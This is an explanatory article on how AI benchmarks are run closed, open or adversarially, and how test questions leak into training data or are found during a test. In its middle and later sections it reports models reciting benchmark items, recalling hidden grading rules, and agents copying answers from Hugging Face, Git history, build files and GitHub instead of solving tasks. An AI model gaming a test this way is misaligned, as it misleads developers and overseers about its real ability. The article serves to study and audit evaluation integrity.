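# Closed, open and adversarial evaluation of AI models: what hidden tests protect and what they cost

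## What are closed, open and adversarial evaluations, and what makes a score valid?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which consist of a set of questions or tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and a method of combining the marks into a score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and websites rank models by them on leaderboards. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a high rank can bring attention and investment. Developers therefore have reason to care about the score as well as the ability it is meant to measure.

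A score depends on the model, the questions and the evaluation protocol, which is the set of rules for who sees the test, who runs it, how often a developer may take it and what the organisers publish. In a closed test, the organisers hide the questions, answers or grading code from developers. They usually also limit submissions, where a submission is one scored attempt by one version of a system. In an open test, they publish the questions, answers and scoring code so that anyone can rerun it. In adversarial testing, people look for inputs on which a particular system fails, rather than using a fixed set of questions. Practitioners call this red-teaming when the aim is to find vulnerabilities. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, treats red-teaming as separate from running benchmarks.

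### Why anyone holds a test set back

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples called the training data. It can do well on those examples by memorising them, so a good score there is weak evidence about how it will do on new ones. Developers therefore set some data aside. They use one portion, the validation data (or development set), to choose between versions of the model that differ in settings, prompt or length of training. They use another portion, the test data, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on examples that played no part in building or choosing it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

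Validation data can't be used both to choose a model and to measure reliably how good it is. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score. That version is probably good, but it probably also got lucky on those particular examples, so its score will overstate how well it does elsewhere. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, trace the warning to a 1973 textbook, which described the error of repeatedly refining a system against the same test data. A 2017 textbook still advises readers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but hardly anyone does, and popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

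Large language models make it harder to keep test data separate from training data, because they are trained on much of the public internet. A test set posted online can end up in the training data by accident.

### One test under three protocols

Suppose a group of pharmacists writes 500 short-answer questions about drug interactions to find out how well a chatbot answers questions of this kind.

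In the closed version, the pharmacists keep the questions and answers on their own server. A developer hands over its model, and the pharmacists run it with their own harness, the software that gives the model questions and tools and collects its answers. The developer gets back one number, say 80%, and may try again twice a month. Nobody outside the group sees the questions. An outsider can read the rules and the leaderboard, but has to trust that the questions are sensible, that the answer key is right and that the pharmacists treated every developer the same.

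Developers of commercial models rarely hand over the model itself, so the pharmacists usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers through an API, the interface by which outside software calls a model. This weakens secrecy. Truong and colleagues compare it with the SAT, the American college admission test. A student leaves the exam with a limited memory of the questions, but the company behind a model receives the full text of every question and can log it. The pharmacists could instead hide only the answers. The developer would then download the 500 questions, run the model on them and upload the responses for marking. This is easy to organise, but a dishonest developer could pay a pharmacist to fill in the answers.

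In the open version, the pharmacists post everything online, including the marking script. The developer runs its model with its own harness, as often as it likes, and sees which 100 questions the model got wrong. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the run, spot an error in the answer key, or discover that the score drops with a different prompt. The outsider usually can't check whether the model was trained on the 500 questions, since that would require access to the training data.

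In adversarial testing, the pharmacists write questions as they test one chatbot, choosing ones they expect it to get wrong. A colleague confirms that each apparent failure is real. After 500 attempts, they have 100 confirmed failures. The 80% success rate isn't comparable to an 80% score on the closed or open version, where the pharmacists fixed the questions before they saw any answers. Here they chose each question based on the chatbot's earlier answers, so the failure rate depends partly on their skill and persistence, and a second chatbot would get different questions. The developer gets 100 worked examples of failure, which are much more useful to it than a percentage. An outsider can try each published example on the same chatbot, but reproducing the 20% failure rate would take a comparable group of pharmacists, and even they might get a different result.

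### Test content and test design

Organisers can hide one part of a test and publish another, so calling a whole test "hidden" or "public" is too coarse. Truong and colleagues distinguish a test's content (its questions, answer keys, grading rules and method of combining scores) from its design (what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so). The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps its live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues recommend that AI tests also keep their content private and make their design public.

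The pharmacists could follow this advice without revealing any questions. They could publish the list of drug classes they cover, the share of questions on each, the question writers' qualifications, and a study comparing chatbots' scores with the quality of their answers to real hospital queries. This would make the test much easier to criticise, though outsiders still couldn't find errors in the answer key.

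### What can go wrong with a score

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim that someone makes from it. The same 80% can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take this view over from psychological and educational testing and write it as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the inference someone wants to draw, and $A$ is the set of assumptions needed to get from one to the other. Even a modest inference needs assumptions. To go from a score on these 500 questions to the model's average score on an endless supply of similar ones, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the test data be independent of the model, that the questions be independent random draws from one population, and that there be enough of them.

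The last requirement is about sampling error, the luck of which questions happened to make it into the test. If the model has probability $p$ of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, each mark is a 1 or a 0 with variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent marks then has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice, evaluators use the observed score as an estimate of $p$. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500} \approx 0.018$, or about 1.8 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, from about 76% to 84%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

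So a rival chatbot with 82% is not clearly better. The comparison is more precise if both chatbots answer the same 500 questions, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If the rival alone is right on 6% of them and the first chatbot alone on 4%, the standard error of the two-point gap is about 1.4 points, so it is still unclear which chatbot is better.

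All this assumes that the questions are independent. If the pharmacists wrote five questions about each of 100 drugs, and a chatbot tended to get all five right or all five wrong, the test would behave more like one with 100 questions, and the standard error would approach 4 points. kobybibas (2025), summarising work on error bars for language-model tests, recommends "clustered" standard errors, which account for such grouping. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a more elaborate statistical model on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

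More questions reduce sampling error. They don't cure the other threats, and the standard error gives no warning of them.

Leakage, also called contamination, occurs when test content reaches a model during training or during the test. Suppose 50 of the 500 questions were in the training data, and the chatbot now answers all 50 correctly instead of 40. Its score rises from 80% to 82%. The standard error falls slightly, to 1.7 points, which makes the inflated score look slightly more trustworthy than the score without leakage.

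Adaptive overfitting means adjusting a system to its earlier scores on a test, producing gains that disappear on new questions. It can happen even if no question leaks, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A developer who picks the best of twenty versions by validation score could do the same with a closed test, given enough submissions.

Training toward the test means preparing a model for a test's type of task or format without using its actual questions. For example, the developer might buy 50,000 practice questions on drug interactions in the pharmacists' style. Whether the score is still valid depends on what it is used to claim. The training may have made the chatbot better at drug interactions, and if so, the score still supports a claim about that skill. It is a less reliable sign of general medical knowledge.

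Questions can also be faulty, with ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong on 15 of the 500 questions, a chatbot that answers every question correctly scores 97%. One that scores 99% probably either shares the pharmacists' errors or has seen the key.

The remaining threat is a mismatch between the test and the claim. Barocas and colleagues note that in the standard version of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, more than 100 of the 1,000 categories are breeds of dog, while only three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A high score is evidence about how well a system recognises those categories, but the claim that it "recognises images" is much broader. Likewise, a score of 80% on written questions about drug interactions doesn't establish that a chatbot would notice a dangerous combination in a patient's record without being asked.

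Hiding a test's content guards against leakage and, when submissions are also limited, against adaptive overfitting. It does not fix a mismatch, and it probably lets faulty questions go uncorrected for longer because fewer people read them.

### How the protocols developed

Closed testing in AI grew out of a funding problem. In the mid-1980s, after an AI boom had turned to bust, Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US military's research agency, restarted American funding for speech and language research by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), who recall this in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think no other sort of programme could have won money at the time. Wayne enlisted NIST to create shared datasets. Researchers built their systems with public data, and the organisers measured performance on data the systems had not seen. According to an account that Barocas and colleagues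 quote, researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour.

NIST still runs evaluations of this kind. In its 2020 speech evaluation, OpenSAT, teams uploaded their systems' outputs, and NIST posted scores on a "progress set" to a leaderboard while the evaluation ran. It held back the test-set scores until after the deadline and released them only to teams that had described their systems. The Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, worked similarly. Netflix withheld about three million ratings, using half for the running leaderboard and half to decide the winner.

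Academic benchmarks moved the hidden test set onto a permanent website. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test from 2016, had teams submit their code, which the organisers ran on a test set that nobody else could read, as Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) describe in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, hid less. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, let developers download the test questions, run their own systems and upload the results for scoring, at most twice a day. Its successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), added a cap of six submissions a month. (Truong and colleagues class GLUE as a benchmark with public content. That is right for the questions, but the answers to several of its test sets had never been public.)

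HELM is an open evaluation. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced it, reports tests of 30 models under the same conditions, and its team published all the results, the models' individual predictions and the code. In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues turned adversarial testing into an ongoing platform, where people write examples to fool a particular model and other people check them. Government has also continued closed testing. In 2026 NIST launched a programme that hides its test data from developers, initially for models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

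Few of these tests are purely closed, open or adversarial, because a protocol combines separate choices. SQuAD had a public development set alongside its hidden test set. HELM is an open test, but only 10 of its 30 models were open, so outsiders needed access to the other 20 to rerun it in full. On Dynaboard, which Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) built to work with Dynabench, developers upload a model, the host runs the benchmarks, and users can then question the same model live. NIST's ARIA programme combines ordinary model testing, red-teaming and trials with human users in realistic settings, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

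## How do test questions get into training data, and what does that do to a score?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) over trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model. During post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot or coding agent, using smaller sets of worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Test questions can enter the training data at either stage, often by accident.

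### Routes into the training data

Test questions enter training data most directly when a web crawl picks up the test's own files. Copies of the questions are harder to keep out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists indirect routes such as blog posts, teaching materials, solution write-ups, and post-training datasets that include benchmark questions.

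In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched the public training data of the model OLMo 2 for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. An educational website in that data had reproduced much of MMLU's electrical-engineering section, with answers and explanations. Overall, they found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions, compared with 1% in the data for the first OLMo. Some of these matches mean little, since a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" appears in many places.

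Godey and colleagues suspected that quality filters had contributed to the rise. Developers score the pages they crawl with a classifier and train only on the highest-scoring ones. The researchers mixed 35 benchmark questions into 99,965 web documents and ranked them all with four of these classifiers. The one used for OLMo 2 put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only that top 5%, a leaked question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. That classifier had learned to favour text that resembles clear answers to questions, so a developer who uses it to find good explanations will collect test questions too.

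A model can also learn from a test's source material. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the likeliest continuation of a passage, and many of its passages come from the how-to site WikiHow. A model trained on WikiHow may have been trained on the right endings even if HellaSwag itself was not in its training data. The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 76.7% on WikiHow passages that appeared word for word in its training data and 72.4% on WikiHow passages overall. But most of the other models also scored two or three points higher on the matched passages, so those passages may be easier.

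Copies of test questions are harder to find when they have been reworded. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points to derivative datasets and to distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. If the older model memorised a test, its outputs can pass the questions on to the newer one.

Closed tests have a route of their own, through the questions that a developer can log when organisers test its model over an API. The log doesn't contain the answer key, but the developer could pay experts to answer the questions. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the questions appear nowhere on the web. (A model with web access can also find answers during the test itself, which is a separate problem.)

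Developers can search their training data for test questions and delete them, a step called decontamination. Godey and colleagues chose not to. They expected people to compare their models with others whose developers might also have skipped this step, and they weren't sure that cleaning the data was in their interest.

### What the detection methods can prove

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls leakage "benchleaking" and training toward the test "benchmaxxing". The two can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. If the supplier of the 50,000 practice questions on drug interactions had copied 50 of them from the pharmacists' real test, training on them would also be leakage, and the developer might not know. Either could explain a score that drops when someone alters the questions slightly. To establish leakage, an auditor needs evidence that the model was exposed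 to specific test content.

**Text overlap.** An auditor with the training data can search it for runs of words from the test. A typical rule, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), flags a question if more than 80% of its eight-word sequences appear in the data. A long match is good evidence that the text was in the data, but not that the model remembers it. The number of questions flagged depends on the rule, and according to *Excess Separability* (2026), rephrased questions evade such searches while still inflating scores. The larger obstacle is that most developers keep their training data private. Reddy and Karmakar instead searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, and found substantial overlap and the correct answer for 13.8% of them. Those questions were available to a crawler, but this doesn't show that any particular model trained on them.

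An auditor who knows which questions leaked still can't tell how much they raised the score. Godey and colleagues compared accuracy on the MMLU questions they had found in OLMo 2's data with accuracy on the rest. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model did 6.2 points better on the questions they had found. But EuroLLM and Llama 3.1, which were trained on other data, also did better on those questions, by 6.4 and 8.4 points. Perhaps all three models' training data included the same websites with the questions on them, or perhaps questions that people copy around the web are easier.

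**Unusually low loss.** Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, the average loss per token is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{1}{p(w_i \mid w_{<i})}$$

where $p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the ones before it,

so a model that gives each actual token a high probability has a low loss. Memorised text has low loss, but so does formulaic text that the model has never seen. An auditor therefore needs something to compare it with.

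An auditor can check whether a model was trained on a test file by using the order of the questions. If the organisers listed them in an arbitrary order, a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any random shuffle. With 99 shuffles for comparison, such a model would give the published order a higher probability than all of them one time in 100. *Excess Separability* describes this as a statistically valid test that needs no assumptions about the model. However, it detects only exposure to the file as a whole, because questions that leaked one at a time, or in paraphrase, leave no trace of the published order.

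Another comparison, CoDeC, measures how the model's confidence on a question changes when other examples come before it. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that extra examples usually help with unseen data but disrupt recall of memorised data. The contamination score is the share of questions on which confidence falls. Both comparisons require the model's token probabilities.

An auditor can check for leakage by giving the model the first half of a test question and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. This works through an ordinary chat interface, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reviews cases of models exactly completing text they had not trained on, so a short ending may be predictable rather than memorised. To find out how often this happens by luck, the auditor also needs to test the model on similar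 text it can't have seen. A model that fails to complete the question may still have trained on it, because a brief round of reinforcement learning can conceal leakage from an earlier stage of training.

Reddy and Karmakar used a variant in which they hid a wrong answer option and asked the model to supply it. Six models gave the exact hidden option 14% of the time on average. This is some evidence that they had seen the questions before, although a wrong option can also be guessable, such as 16 when the others are 2, 4 and 8. Their headline figure of 72.5% is much less persuasive because it also counts questions where the model filled in a missing word from the question itself, and language models are good at predicting missing words from context. Their set-up also seems to have a fault, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on their sample of original questions, barely above the 25% expected from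 guessing among four options.

If a model writes out a complete test question without being shown any part of it, predictable wording is a much less plausible explanation. Qin and colleagues based their study on this.

### Four base models and twenty benchmarks

Evaluators usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples followed by a new question. After answering, the model tends to keep writing questions and answers in the same format, so evaluators normally cut it off. Qin and colleagues instead let it continue up to the output limit, then searched the output for other questions from the same test set, excluding any in the prompt.

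In one case they found, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered question 66 of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, and then wrote out questions 67 to 70 in order, with the benchmark's own solutions. It also copied the typo "examble" from the original, which a model would have no reason to produce even if it could work out the solutions by itself.

Their matching rule was strict. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, together in one item. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. On HumanEval, a different program that solved the problem didn't count. They applied the rule to four public base models on 20 benchmarks, then took each model's ordinary test results and recomputed the score with every leaked question marked wrong. They call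 the result the Anti-Hack score:

$$\text{Anti-Hack} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly and not leaked}}{\text{all questions}}$$

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

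ERNIE drops from first place to last. Its leakage also extended beyond programming, as it reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA (graduate-level science).

The evidence of leakage is strong. One exception is WinoGrande, where all four models matched 13% to 14% of the questions. Its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can write the other, and Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence. The strict rule also misses a lot of leakage. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with different reference solutions, and ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the problems but matched the new solution for only 6.1%. So a result of zero, which all four models got on several benchmarks, doesn't show that the training data was clean.

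The new ranking is less certain than the evidence of leakage, because the Anti-Hack score is calculated as if a model would have failed every question it had memorised. This lowers ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA from 98.6% to 14.2%. Yet the published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 97% of the questions it did not recite, compared with 99% of those it did. It probably could have answered most of the recited questions without memorising them, since DeepSeek's model scored 95.8% on the same test without reciting any.

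On GPQA, by contrast, ERNIE got about 76% of the recited questions right and 50% of the others. DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models scored close to 50% on the whole test, so leakage may have raised ERNIE's score by around nine points, from 50% to 59%.

Dropping the leaked questions from each test instead of marking them wrong lowers ERNIE's average by only about one point, to 84, and leaves it in first place. That correction is too small, since some of the remaining questions probably leaked as well, and only six HumanEval problems remain. ERNIE's score without leakage is probably between 69 and 84, and the other three models all fall inside that range. Because of the leakage, we can't tell from these scores whether ERNIE is the best or the worst of the four.

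### Recalling the grading rules

Leakage in post-training can take a different form for coding agents, because they don't answer multiple-choice questions. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task to complete on a computer, then grades the result with test scripts hidden from the agent. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reported that its Kimi K3.1 Pro model scored 65.7% on version 4.0 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

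Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker then reported, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (November 2026), that the model stated rules found only in those scripts as if they were part of its instructions. According to Qin and colleagues, it did this in 23.3% of its attempts, compared with none of the attempts by its predecessor, Kimi K3. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

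Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the task or in anything the model had read while working. It flagged K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on 1 of 63. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap that large would arise less than 2% of the time. When Qin and colleagues instead prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

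These are weaker signs than a recited typo. In one flagged task, which was to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. But harmony textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, so a model trained on them could perhaps have guessed the ranges. The judge can also be wrong, and Qin and colleagues call its findings "candidates". The edited tasks are better evidence, because a model that was inferring sensible rules from the task should have inferred different ones when the task changed. They still don't show whether Moonshot trained on the scripts or on something derived from them.

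### Leakage and faulty tests

Knowing an unstated rule is especially useful when the test is faulty. The clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. Each task gives the model a description of a problem and the code from before the human fix. The model writes its own fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 by having engineers screen out bad tasks.

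OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task asked for a change to a diagram tool, and its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

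The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where bad tests would be expected. OpenAI found faults in about 82 of the full 500 tasks, or 16%, and there could be more among the ones it didn't examine.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the benchmark's tasks in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 was given the answers, so OpenAI used a second model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini produced the changed line of code when given little more than a task's identification number. The audit gives no rate for each model, so it doesn't show which had the most exposure. The fixes were public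 in the projects' repositories, so the audit also doesn't show that anyone trained on the benchmark's own files.

Faulty tests make this exposure more valuable. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that a model can pass only by knowing an unstated detail, $a$ its success rate on the sound tasks, and $r$ the share of faulty tasks on which it recalls the detail and passes. Its score is then

$$S = (1-f)\,a + f\,r$$

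If none of the faults that OpenAI found can be overcome without recall, then $f = 0.16$, and a perfect programmer with no exposure to the tasks would score 84%. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks would score about 80% with no recall and 88% if it recalled half the missing details. The best reported score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. As models approach 84%, recall becomes the main way left to raise their scores.

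OpenAI's example fits this account. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included a statement that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software.

Memorized answers can also hide faulty tasks. If every model fails a faulty task, somebody may investigate, but once models start passing it from memory, the task looks merely hard and the fault is easier to miss. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure, though a later audit found problems there too.

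### Why a good score on a second test doesn't clear a model

A natural way to check for leakage is to give the model another test, since a model that memorised the first should do badly on the second. Godey and colleagues tested this by deliberately contaminating their own models.

In one experiment, researchers continued training a partly trained model on a mixture of ordinary text and benchmark test sets. They compared the result, Garlic, with Pepper, a version trained without the added test sets. Adding the test sets raised MMLU accuracy from 52.0% to 64.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 52.2% to 79.8% in the 24-billion-parameter model. The models still made mistakes on the tests they had trained on, and the 8-billion-parameter model needed a mixture with 16% test data to match Qwen2-7B, a competing model. The ordinary text in the mixture seems to have limited pure memorisation.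 Above 75% test data, the models memorised the questions, and a small change to the prompt's format could then wreck their scores.

So a model trained on leaked test questions won't necessarily score a suspicious 100%. The leakage also didn't make the models fail on other tests. Godey and colleagues evaluated the 8-billion-parameter models on four tests that they had left out of the training mixture. On CareQA, a healthcare test, accuracy rose from 39.4% for Pepper to 56.3% for the Garlic version with 16% test data. Scores rose slightly on PROST and StoryCloze and barely changed on ANLI.

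The models may have gained 17 points on CareQA because they learned medical facts from the leaked tests, since MMLU has sections on subjects such as anatomy, or because they became better at answering exam questions. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and if the first is right, part of the gain is real knowledge. Either way, an auditor who used CareQA as the clean second test would have seen a strong score and cleared a model deliberately trained on test sets.

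A second test is better evidence when it repeats the first one's design with new questions, because the auditor can then look for a gap between the two scores. A good score on a different test can't rule out leakage on the first. The Garlic models' writing did get worse, though their test scores didn't show it. Another language model, acting as judge, rated their stories about half a point lower for coherence, style and originality, while grammar hardly changed.

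### Keeping questions out

Many organisers put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in their test files. Developers can search for the string and delete any document that contains it before training. An auditor can also prompt a trained model for the string. If the model produces it, the training data almost certainly included a document containing it. If the model doesn't, the auditor has learned little, since a model can be trained on a string without memorising it.

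The filter works only if the developer applies it and the copies still contain the string. Someone who pastes three questions into a blog post will probably leave the string out, and a paraphrased or translated copy probably won't contain it either.

Organisers can also encrypt the files, or put them in a password-protected archive and publish the password next to it. A person can still open the archive in seconds, but a crawler that doesn't use the password collects only scrambled data. This guards against accidental collection of the original file, but not against a user posting the decrypted questions elsewhere or a developer deliberately opening the archive to get them. OpenAI recommends both password protection and strict filtering by canary string. Neither would have helped much with SWE-bench, whose problems and solutions were on the web before anyone made them into a test.

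A clean audit also goes out of date, because the benchmark may leak through a later web crawl, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns. The paper recommends recording, among other things, what kind of leakage the auditor looked for, how often the method gives false alarms, and how long the test had been public when the model's training data ended.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. When a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) reads a prompt, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for every token at each of its layers. To write an answer, it needs only the keys, the values and one more vector, from the second-to-last layer at the final token. Ordinary training needs the tokens themselves, so the proposal is to release these numbers for each question instead of its text, along with the answer in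 plain text. Since the numbers are specific to one model, an evaluator would have to translate them for every other model. Al-Lawati and colleagues think this is feasible because separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations.

The proposal requires that nobody can practically recover the text and that a model responds to the numbers much as it would to the original question. These requirements seem hard to satisfy together, because if the model responds as it would to the original, an evaluator could add "repeat the question above word for word" and read the answer. Also, in a standard Transformer, the first layer's values depend only on each token and the model's weights, so anyone with the weights could compute the values for the whole vocabulary and look up the question token by token. Translation also adds error to the score, and an evaluator who saw a wrong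 answer couldn't easily tell whether the model had failed the question or had received a garbled version of it.

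## Is a test still hidden if the model can search the web and run code?

Clean training data doesn't protect a test if the model can look up the answers while taking it. Suppose one of the pharmacists posted ten of the hidden questions, with answers, on a teaching blog last week. A chatbot that finished training a year ago can't have memorised them, and an audit of its training data wouldn't find them. But if the chatbot can search the web, it may find the blog and copy the answers. A model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps is called an agent.

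*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines search-time contamination as an agent retrieving clues to an answer from material derived from the test itself. A chatbot looking up a drug in a medical database doesn't count, because a pharmacist would do the same.

How much the leak raises a score depends on how often the agent finds an answer and on whether it needed the help:

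$$\text{inflation} = s\,(a_{\text{open}} - a_{\text{blocked}})$$

where $s$ is the share of questions on which the agent finds a leaked answer, $a_{\text{open}}$ is its accuracy on those questions, and $a_{\text{blocked}}$ is its accuracy on the same questions once the evaluator blocks the source.

### Answers on the web

Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents in mid-2025. Researchers share models and datasets on a site called Hugging Face, and the study counted a question as affected if the agent retrieved a page from that site with the benchmark's name in its address. This happened on about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test written by experts in many fields. The rate was 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA and about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In one case, an agent worked out a wrong answer, compared it with the posted answer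 and submitted the posted one. HLE's organisers had restricted access to the official files, but other people had uploaded open copies, some with the canary string removed.

On HLE, one of the agents was about 20 points more accurate on the affected questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the overall HLE score was inflated by only about half a point, but this estimate covers only one website. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when Han and colleagues limited searches to pages older than the benchmark. This suggests that newer pages had helped, although some may have been legitimate sources.

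Answers to older tests can be much easier to find. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished search results that only point to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contain the question's wording, and pages that give both the question and its answer. The agent found explicit answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, but only about 1% in MedXpertQA, a newer set. Exam-preparation sites and forums often repost the older questions.

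Their estimate that leakage can raise a score by up to 4% is less convincing. It seems to come from 149 HLE questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 where its searches never turned up a suspicious address. These scores cover different sets of questions, and a four-point gap could easily be chance when one set has only 77. The agent found explicit answers to just 3 of the 149. On MedMCQA, it scored higher on the questions without suspicious results (90.2%) than it did overall (87.3%). Rerunning the same questions with the source blocked, as Han and colleagues did, is a better method.

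BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that require an agent to navigate the web. Anthropic first reported a score of 86.81% for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 in which one agent delegates research to others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records a correction a month later, after an improved detection system flagged 11 questions (0.9%) that the agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on the test. Only five were still correct after blocking, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

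For the single-agent version of Opus 4.6, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them. This probably lowered the score too much, since most of the multi-agent version's flagged answers were still correct when rerun. In either case, the change in score is much smaller than the test's standard error of about one point. The correction can't account for leaks that the improved system missed.

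### Answers in the test environment

Coding agents can find answers without a search engine. Tests like SWE-bench Verified start from a project's code before the human fix. Most projects use Git, which keeps a history of every change. If the organisers copy the whole project and rewind it, the later fix may still be in the history. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified found agents looking there. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four agent benchmarks the models' developers used exposed solutions through Git history or web search. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that also copied code from leftover build files and a second copy of the source folder.

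The effect on a score can be large. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. They found that on 351 of the tasks one frontier model had passed, it had copied the solution word for word from GitHub, where the projects' code is public. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks again. The test then had 731 tasks, so $s$ is 48%. Accuracy on the affected tasks fell from 100% to 68%, which makes the inflation about 16 points. Some of that drop could be chance, because a model may fail a task on a second try anyway. The inflation is still far larger than on BrowseComp, perhaps because a coding agent knows which project it is working on and therefore where to find the fix.

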